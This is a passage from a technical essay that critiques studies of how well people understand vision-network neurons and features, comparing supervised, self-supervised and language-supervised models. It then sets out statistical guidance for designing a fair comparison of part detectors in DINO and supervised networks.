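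The 80% accuracy also depends on using the photographs that activate each neuron most strongly. When the team repeated the task for a ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 with new photographs from around the 99th percentile of each neuron's activations, accuracy fell sharply. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The neurons that people understood best in the easy version did not reliably remain the best understood in the harder ones. People had mostly learned what activates a neuron most strongly, a weakness shared by labels based on top-activating images.

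### Replacing the participants

The human study cost about $12,000 and covered 767 neurons. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that does the same task by comparing images. The program uses DreamSim, a model that other researchers adjusted to match human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

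Call the new photograph that activates the neuron strongly q⁺ and the other one q⁻. Let E⁺ and E⁻ be the strongly and weakly activating examples, and let s be the average similarity between a photograph and a set of examples. The program calculates

d = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]

and turns d into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/0.16))

Suppose q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.40. Then d is 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and p is 0.90. The neuron's score is the average of p over 20 such trials. (The paper's formula multiplies d by 0.16, but that could never give a score above 0.66, so the program presumably divides.)

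Across individual neurons, the score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The team then used the score to pick the 42 untested neurons predicted to be easiest and the 42 predicted to be hardest in each of two networks, and showed them to 236 new participants. People did best on the neurons predicted to be easiest, worst on those predicted to be hardest, and in between on randomly chosen ones. This is a stronger test than the correlation because the team made the predictions before collecting the human data.

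The team scored more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The networks' averages ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet at the top. Most of the difference came from the worst neurons, since nearly every network had some with scores around 0.95. More accurate networks tended to score lower, but the correlation was moderate (−0.54) and leaves about 70% of the variation between networks unexplained. All 835 networks had at least some final training on ImageNet labels, so the survey provides little evidence about self-supervised networks before that training.

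A high score may not be desirable, because it may partly reflect how simple a network's neurons are. Zimmermann and colleagues followed a ResNet-50 through 100 passes over ImageNet. Its average score was above chance before any training, when many of its neurons seemed to respond to colour. The average jumped to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while accuracy kept rising. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognize.

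The program also found no systematic difference between a layer's original neurons and the features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder, but Colin and colleagues found that people understood learned directions better than neurons. The autoencoder test was exploratory, and the two studies used different methods to find their directions.

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes two other automatic measures. One measures how clear the common theme of a neuron's examples is, and the other measures how many distinct meanings the examples contain. The paper compares both with human judgements. None of these automatic measures can be more informative than the human task behind it, and that task turned out to have a flaw.

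### Choosing by elimination

If a neuron's weakly activating examples all show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a person can tell that the answer is the other one without knowing what the neuron responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, by four members of the team that had compared neurons with learned directions, tested how much this helps. They kept the weakly activating examples but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of each neuron's activation ranking (25,000th out of 50,000).

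If the task measured only understanding of the neuron, people should now have had to guess. They still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Neither margin of error includes 50%, and the two margins don't overlap. Elimination therefore helps people choose correctly, and it helps more with the ResNet-50 than with the ViT-B/32.

In the original study, the ResNet-50 had scored 83% and the transformer 80%. The new paper subtracts each network's baseline and concludes that the order reverses. That conclusion depends on how one makes the correction:

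| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published accuracy | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy without the useful images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23.0 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Subtracting each network's baseline from its score puts the transformer ahead, but the ResNet could gain at most 40 points above its baseline, while the transformer could gain 46.4. The last row estimates how often people know the answer, assuming that they answer by elimination when they don't. By this estimate, the networks are practically equal. The control experiment is good evidence that raw scores from this task are not comparable between networks, but it doesn't establish that the transformer is easier to understand.

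### Pointing and describing

Colin's team replaced the choice between two photographs with two new tasks. The team compared six vision transformers, of which two were supervised (ViT-S and ViT-B), two self-supervised (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two language-supervised (CLIP and SigLIP). All but ViT-S are the same size. For each model, the team trained a sparse autoencoder on the last layer's representation of ImageNet photographs. Each autoencoder had ten times as many features as the layer had neurons.

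To decide which features to test, the team trained a linear classifier on each network to recognize ImageNet classes. It chose 559 photographs covering the broader categories those classes belong to, and for each photograph it took the three features that mattered most to the classifier's prediction. It left out features active on more than 10% of image patches. The same feature often mattered for several photographs, so this gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per network.

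For each feature, participants saw a picture constructed with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where in those photographs the feature was active. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes. In the first task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be strongest. In the second, they wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from the 377 people who passed its checks.

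A click earns a score for *localizability*, based on the heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels that are no stronger than the one the participant clicked, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise

Suppose a feature is active only in a small spot, so 80% of the pixels are below the average and m is 0.8. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.875, and one at the 40th percentile scores 0.25. A click on a pixel of average strength always scores 0.5.

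The team calls this scale "chance-anchored", but 0.5 is not what random clicking would earn. If p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, the average score works out as

0.75 − m/2

This equals 0.5 only when m is 0.5. For the feature with the small spot, it is 0.35. The first version of *Capability ≠ Interpretability* stated that random clicks score 0.5 on average, and the revised version drops that sentence. The error probably doesn't favour the supervised networks, because it makes small, concentrated features look harder, and the team found that networks with more concentrated features scored higher. But the score expected by chance still varies between features, which the scale was meant to prevent.

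The team scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and small crops around the most active spot in the nine photographs. Descriptions paired with the wrong feature average 0.19. *Agreement* is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, according to a language model. The table gives the results, with localizability multiplied by 100:

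| Network | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The larger supervised network scored higher than all four networks trained in other ways, and the differences in localizability and plausibility are statistically significant. The two self-supervised networks differ in localizability by 8.6 points and the two language-supervised networks by 8.3, so neither kind of training is associated with a particular level of it. Size may also matter, since the two supervised networks are 5.7 points apart, nearly as large a gap as the one between ViT-B and CLIP. The smaller supervised network scores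 about the same as CLIP and DINOv3.

People were most confident about DINOv2, although they located its features worst and agreed least about what those features were. The confidence ratings are close together, so DINOv2's first place may not mean much, but confidence clearly did not identify the networks people understood best. Confidence can still be informative within a network, since in the 2023 study people's more confident answers about photographs were more often correct for nearly every network.

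### How secure is the supervised lead?

The team also scored the descriptions with six other image-text models, including SigLIP, and the supervised ViT-B stayed ahead of the four other networks of its size every time. This makes it unlikely that CLIP's biases produced the result.

It also trained a second sparse autoencoder on each network, starting from different random weights. About 80% of ViT-B's features reappeared in the second autoencoder, but only about half of CLIP's and DINOv3's did. Among the features that reappeared, both supervised networks still led on localizability.

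Changing the heatmaps mattered more. The team rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another method for estimating which parts of an image a feature responds to (it uses the same statistical measure as CKA):

| Network | Score with RISE | Score with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
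| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

ViT-B still ranks first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller supervised network falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The paper says the broad order is preserved, which is fair for the top and bottom of the table. But this order is not good evidence that supervised networks in general are easier to understand than DINOv3 or CLIP. Participants had seen RISE heatmaps while learning each feature, so their clicks may fit RISE better.

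The choice of features could also favour supervised training, though this is an untested inference. The team selected the features that mattered most for recognizing ImageNet classes, and it used ImageNet photographs at every stage. A network trained on ImageNet labels probably has features that match those classes, which people have words for. Some of CLIP's and SigLIP's clearest features may respond to things that ImageNet rarely shows, such as flags or written words. To test this, one could choose features at random, or by their importance for a task without class names, such as estimating depth.

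The clicking task may have a problem similar to the corn problem. The main object in an ImageNet photograph is usually easy to find, so a person who doesn't understand the feature can click on that object and will often be right if the feature responds to it. This shortcut would help most with networks whose important features follow the labelled object, and those might again be the supervised ones. The team used a control to expose elimination in the older task. The same kind of control would work here, with participants clicking after they see explanations of an unrelated feature, but the paper doesn't report one.

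Another doubt concerns the autoencoders, which reproduced about 71% of the variation in the supervised networks' activations, compared with 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP. The paper argues that reconstruction can't explain the results, because the two supervised networks have equally good reconstructions but different localizability. But across all six networks, the correlation between reconstruction and plausibility is about −0.94 by the paper's figures, so people tended to give better descriptions for networks whose autoencoders left out more. The autoencoders may have left out the parts of the supervised networks that people would find hardest to understand, which would make those networks seem clearer than they are. With only six networks, the correlation could also be a coincidence.

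### What six networks can say about accuracy

The paper's title comes from its finding that how easily people understand a model's features is not related to how well the model performs. Localizability correlated at −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy and at −0.54 with accuracy at dividing images into labelled regions. Neither correlation is statistically significant, and the paper concludes that interpretability is "orthogonal" to task performance.

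Six networks are far too few for that conclusion. With six data points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to reach the usual threshold for significance. The 95% margin of error around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54, so the data are compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate benefit. For both benchmarks, all three measures of understanding have negative correlations with performance, the strongest being −0.77. These are not six independent results, because they come from the same networks, but they point the same way as the −0.54 that Zimmermann's team found across 835 networks. A mild trade-off fits the two studies at least as well as no relationship. (A third benchmark, on telling which patches belong to the same object, gave correlations near zero.)

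There is also some doubt about which statistic the paper reports. It calls most of these figures Spearman correlations, which compare ranks. For six networks without ties, the formula reduces to

ρ = 1 − D/35

where D is the sum of the squared differences in rank, which is always an even number. The possible values near the top are therefore 1, 0.943, 0.886, 0.829 and so on. Printed values such as 0.91, 0.99 and −0.48 are not among them, so these are probably ordinary Pearson correlations, which a single unusual network can change a great deal. The correlation of 0.714 between the RISE and HSIC scores in the appendix is a genuine Spearman value.

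The team found the strongest relationship with *locality*, which is how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. They calculated it by applying to pixels the same formula they had used to measure how closely a direction lines up with one neuron. The result is 0 for an even heatmap and 1 if all the activity is in one pixel. Locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. This makes sense, because people can more easily tell what a feature responds to when it is active on a dog's ear than when it is active across half the picture.

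The team also tested whether the networks' similarity judgments match people's. On one dataset, networks that matched people more closely on broad distinctions, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, also had features that people understood better, with correlations of about 0.85. On a second dataset, the correlations were positive but not significant. Matching people on fine distinctions, such as between two species of butterfly, was not clearly related to how well people understood the features.

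The paper reports correlations between 11 properties of the networks and three measures of understanding. With 33 tests, one or two would probably look significant by chance. Seven were significant, but only the correlation of 0.99 between locality and plausibility would remain so after a strict correction for multiple tests. Even that correlation is hard to interpret, because the RISE heatmaps that determine a feature's locality also determine which crops the team compared with the descriptions. A concentrated heatmap may simply produce crops that are easier to match to words.

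Evidence from individual neurons gives less support to the idea that locality helps people understand features. In the 2023 study, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether people understood neurons better when their activation maps had a clear local peak, and found correlations from −0.24 to 0.14 across seven convolutional networks. Both results can be right, because this one compares neurons within a network and the other compares averages between transformers. But if concentrated activity itself helped people, we would expect at least some effect within networks too.

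A better test is to change one network and measure it again. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* compares DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 adjusted to match human similarity judgements. People understood the adjusted network significantly better than the other two, and its features tended to be more localized. This supports a link between human-like similarity, locality and understanding, but the adjustment changed several things at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

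No independent group appears to have replicated the comparison of the six transformers since it came out in May 2026. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) again reports that supervised networks are easier to understand, but it is by three of the same four researchers. *From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (2026), by the same three, describes the body of work comparing models as thin. The revised version of the May paper now limits the supervised lead to networks of the same size, and it says that locality and broad agreement with human judgements "might" close the gap, where the first version said they "can".

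### Is easier to understand better?

Understandable features help people check a model. A doctor who can see that a network's diagnosis depends on a mark left by the scanner can reject that diagnosis. Benchmark scores don't measure how understandable a model's features are, so it is reasonable to want a separate measure, even if understandability turns out to be mildly at odds with accuracy.

But a model can score high for undesirable reasons. The ResNet-50 scored highest after one pass through its training data, when it was still a poor classifier. The adjusted version of DINOv2 had features that were easier to understand but visually less rich, so it may have lost some detail. Colin's team raises the possibility that the newer networks have features that help with the task but that people can't readily interpret. Forcing such a network to use simpler features could make it less capable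 without making its mistakes easier to predict.

The new tasks also don't test whether people can tell if a feature is present in a photograph, which matters for checking a model. Participants only had to say where the feature was or what it represented. Someone could correctly describe and locate the dogs' ears in a feature's photographs without knowing that the feature also responds to folded cloth.

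## How would one design a fair comparison?

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether self-distillation, the method behind DINO, yields more part detectors than supervised training. The existing evidence is mixed. You found more neurons for parts in a contrastive network than in a supervised one, but in the study by Walmer and colleagues, the supervised transformer was slightly better on parts than DINO. Both studies tested only one network per method.

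### A prediction that could fail

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that researchers have too often relied on appealing pictures instead of tests. A vivid picture makes people feel that they understand a network, even if the picture is inaccurate. Researchers can also see in it what they already believe. One of their examples is the saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that many methods for making these maps gave nearly the same map after all the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Another is a neuron in a language model that seemed to track whether a text was positive or negative. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) ablated it, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

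Leavitt and Morcos recommend starting from a hypothesis that an experiment could contradict, and they show how to strengthen a vague one step by step. The same can be done here:

| Hypothesis | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Self-distillation learns the parts of things | Too vague to test |
| Self-distilled networks contain part detectors | Probably true of most networks, whatever their training |
| They contain a larger share of part detectors than supervised networks do | Testable, but the cause could be the cropped photographs |
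| The share is at least 5 points larger when both kinds of network learn from the same crops, and ablating these neurons harms recognition of the matching part | Harder to satisfy by accident |

The researcher should also write down what would count as failure. If the range within the margin of error for the difference lies entirely below 5 points, the prediction was wrong. If the range includes both 0 and 5, the experiment is inconclusive.

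### Matching the training

Both kinds of network should have the same architecture, such as a small vision transformer, and learn from the same ImageNet photographs, with DINO ignoring the labels. Cropping is harder to match because DINO relies on it. The best solution is to train four kinds of network, using each method with and without DINO's small crops. If the supervised networks gain as many part detectors from the small crops as the DINO networks do, the crops are the more likely cause.

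There is no neutral way to define training length. DINO processes several crops of each photograph at every step, so it does more work per pass through the data than a method that processes one crop. A reasonable rule is to give both methods the same number of crops of each size and save copies of the networks during training, so the researcher can check whether the result of the comparison depends on when training stopped.

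A researcher who examines DINO's teacher network, whose weights are a running average, should average the supervised network's weights in the same way.

Identical settings can still be unfair if they suit one method better. The study should therefore report every network's accuracy. If the supervised networks do much worse than usual for their architecture, the study has compared DINO with badly trained supervised networks.

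### Rules set in advance

Researchers should choose the layers, the thresholds and the definition of a part detector before they see any results. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) shows how much such choices can matter. It looked for the components behind one behaviour of a small language model, using a planned grid of 18,480 combinations of analysis choices. Its flip rate, a measure of how often the conclusion changes between defensible choices, was 0.73. Counting neurons is a different kind of analysis, but it involves many similar choices.

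Moving by a single layer can change the result. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied a technique that scores each patch of an image for the object's class, as if the patch were the final class token. In the next-to-last layer of a large DINOv2 model, background patches tended to score higher for an animal's class than patches on the animal itself, the opposite of what one would expect. In the last layer, neither group clearly scored higher.

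For the part detectors, a simple rule is to sample neurons equally from the feed-forward layers of every block and report each block separately. The sample must be random and include neurons that never respond, counted as non-detectors.

With a limited budget, it is usually better to test more neurons than to test each one more thoroughly. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 neurons, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* found that scores based on 30 neurons varied by about 0.014 around the full result. Keeping all 80 neurons but using only one image and three trials for each gave a variation of 0.028. (The paper's figure of 0.006 for 60 neurons is probably too optimistic as a guide to the whole network, because those 60 are three quarters of the sample they are compared with.)

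*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) exempts exploratory work from its standards, which seems right. A researcher can freely explore one network to develop a hypothesis, as long as they test it on other networks.

### Blind raters and two baselines

Raters see photographs that span a neuron's whole range of activation, with the active areas marked. They decide whether the neuron responds to a part of an object, a whole object, something else or nothing they can identify. If it responds to a part, they name the part. A second group then uses that name to predict the neuron's response to new photographs. Some of the new photographs should show the object with the part hidden, because a neuron for dogs' ears should respond much less to a dog whose ears are hidden.

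Participants should not know which network a neuron comes from, so neurons from all the networks should appear in one shuffled list. Some trials should use uninformative examples to measure the score people get without understanding a neuron, which can differ between networks. Researchers should also set the rules for excluding careless raters beforehand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* did this and kept 377 of about 440 participants.

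The list should also include neurons from untrained networks of the same architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper collects similar failures in AI, including sparse autoencoders that found seemingly interpretable features in networks with random weights. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026), an untrained network even matched activity in V1, the brain's first visual area, better than a network trained in the usual way.

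The other baseline is a random rotation of each layer. If DINO's advantage remains after rotation, it isn't specific to neurons. For example, DINO's layers might respond to smaller areas of the image, which would make almost any direction look like a part detector. If the advantage disappears, the networks may differ only in how well their features line up with neurons, and linear probes for parts would help check this.

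Dozens of random rotations are too many for raters to judge, but they can be scored automatically. If a layer has more part detectors than each of 20 random rotations of it, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

### Testing whether the network uses the neurons

Because DINO doesn't name objects, the researcher trains the same kind of linear probe on every network's output to recognize parts, then ablates the supposed detectors. Ablating the ear neurons should reduce accuracy on ears more than on wheels, and more than ablating random neurons with similar average activations does. The researcher should also ablate groups of neurons, in case several carry the same information. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) calls for clear criteria for success or failure in such tests, so the researcher should say beforehand how large a drop in accuracy would count as success.

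The software also needs checking. Bocini first ran his procedure with the neuron's activation multiplied by 1, which should change nothing, and excluded any image whose output differed from the original by more than a millionth.

Ablation can show that a trained network uses its part detectors, but not that it needed to develop them. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need class-selective neurons by penalizing class selectivity during training. They found that the networks largely didn't need it, and that reducing it sometimes improved performance. A similar experiment would be needed to support the claim that self-distillation works well because of its part detectors.

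### Reporting every neuron

The results should include the baselines and the score of every sampled neuron, because a dozen clear ear and wheel detectors could come from a network with almost any share of part detectors. If the report includes pictures, it can show the neurons at fixed percentiles of the ranking, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, for each method.

### How many neurons?

Suppose that raters identify 48 of 80 neurons (60%) as part detectors in a DINO network and 40 of 80 (50%) in a supervised one. The standard error of the difference is

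SE = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 80 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 80) = 0.078

or 7.8 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is about twice that, so the true difference between these two networks could plausibly be anywhere from −5 to 25 points. The result is not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

To find out how many neurons would be enough, one first chooses the power, which is the probability of getting a significant result if the difference is real. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number per network is

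n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The same calculation works for any yes-or-no judgement, such as whether a neuron is interpretable. Part detectors may well be rarer in real networks than in this example. Distinguishing a network with 15% part detectors from one with 10% would require about 683 neurons per network.

### Why more neurons are not enough

With 385 neurons from each network, the researcher could make a fairly reliable claim about those two networks. But the hypothesis is about self-distillation, and the 385 neurons all come from a single training run, so they are not independent trials of the method. If that run happened to produce many part detectors, that chance result would affect the whole sample.

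Suppose that the two methods are in fact equal, with an average of 50% part detectors, but that networks trained by the same method vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. (This figure is invented.) The researcher trains one network per method and treats the neurons as independent:

| Neurons per network | Standard error the researcher calculates | Actual standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
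| 80 | 7.9 points | 10.6 points | 14% |
| 385 | 3.6 points | 7.9 points | 37% |
| 2,000 | 1.6 points | 7.2 points | 67% |

The false positive rate should be 5%. Adding neurons raises it, because the researcher measures a chance difference between two networks more precisely and mistakes it for a difference between methods.

With m networks per method and n neurons from each, the actual standard error is

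SE = √(2τ² / m + [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (mn))

where τ is the standard deviation between networks of the same method, and p₁ and p₂ are the two methods' average shares. More neurons shrink only the second term. If the true shares are 60% and 50% and τ is 5 points, ten networks per method with 80 neurons each give a standard error of 3.3 points. Taking all 800 neurons from one network per method would require the same amount of rating but give a standard error of 7.5 points.

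The analysis should then reduce each network to one number, its share of part detectors, and compare the ten numbers for DINO with the ten for supervised training. This design has about 80% power. Three networks per method would be too few for a simple rank-based test, because all three networks from one method would score higher than all three from the other 10% of the time by chance. With four per method, the equivalent result would occur by chance 3% of the time.

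Nobody seems to have measured τ for part detectors in DINO. The three AlexNets that Bau and colleagues trained had similar numbers of detectors, which is encouraging, but other properties vary a lot between runs. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) trained ten networks for each of several architectures, changing only the random starting weights. For each layer, they calculated the distances between a network's responses to every pair of 1,000 images, then measured how much of the variation in these distances two networks shared. In one architecture, the shared variation fell to 44% in the later layers, although all ten networks were between 84.4% and 85.9% accurate. Training on entirely different photographs of the same categories made about as much difference as changing the starting weights. Mehrer and colleagues suggest basing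 conclusions on groups of networks.

Other studies found more agreement. *Visual perception of liquids* (2020) reports very similar layer activity in 100 networks with different starting weights, though it used CKA and a different task. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (2025) compared networks after further training on bird photographs. Average concept similarity was about 0.89 between two DINO networks and about 0.80 between DINO and MAE. The two DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, so independently trained ones would probably differ more.

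Schaffer and colleagues give a reason to expect large differences in at least some properties. They trained small transformers on artificial images, with three runs per setting, and found that the same task and data could lead to opposite patterns of patch scores. They also proved that a toy transformer can produce exactly the same outputs with either pattern, so its training loss is the same for both.

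The test photographs are also a sample, so the researcher should check how much the result changes with different ones. In the comparison with brain activity, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* found that uncertainty from the choice of images was much larger than the variation between five training runs.

### When only published models are available

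Many researchers can't afford to train 20 or more networks, so they download existing ones. These usually differ in training data, augmentation and length as well as method. A figure from Schaffer and colleagues shows the danger. It is the share of images in which the object's patches score higher than the background for the correct class:

| Model | Training | Share of images |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Supervised | 98.4% |
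| DeiT-S/16 | Supervised | 1.4% |
| DINOv2-S/14 | Self-distillation | 96.7% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Self-distillation | 94.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | Self-distillation | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-g/14 | Self-distillation | 75.6% |

The smallest DINOv2 is 95 points ahead of DeiT-S but about 2 points behind ViT-S. Both are supervised transformers in its size class, so a researcher who compared it with only one of them could reach different conclusions about self-distillation, depending on which one they chose.

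With published models, the researcher should claim a difference between models, not between training methods. For example, 385 neurons per model can support the claim that a particular DINOv2 model has more part detectors than a particular supervised model, in the layers studied and under the rule used to identify detectors. Testing several models from different developers would show how far the result extends, but models from one family may share data and code, so they don't count as independent training runs.

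*Capability ≠ Interpretability* goes further and attributes the lower scores of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP to "foundation-style pretraining itself", although it lists the possible effect of training data among its limitations. Its experiment supports the narrower claim that people understood the tested features of these four published models less well than those of one published supervised model of the same size.
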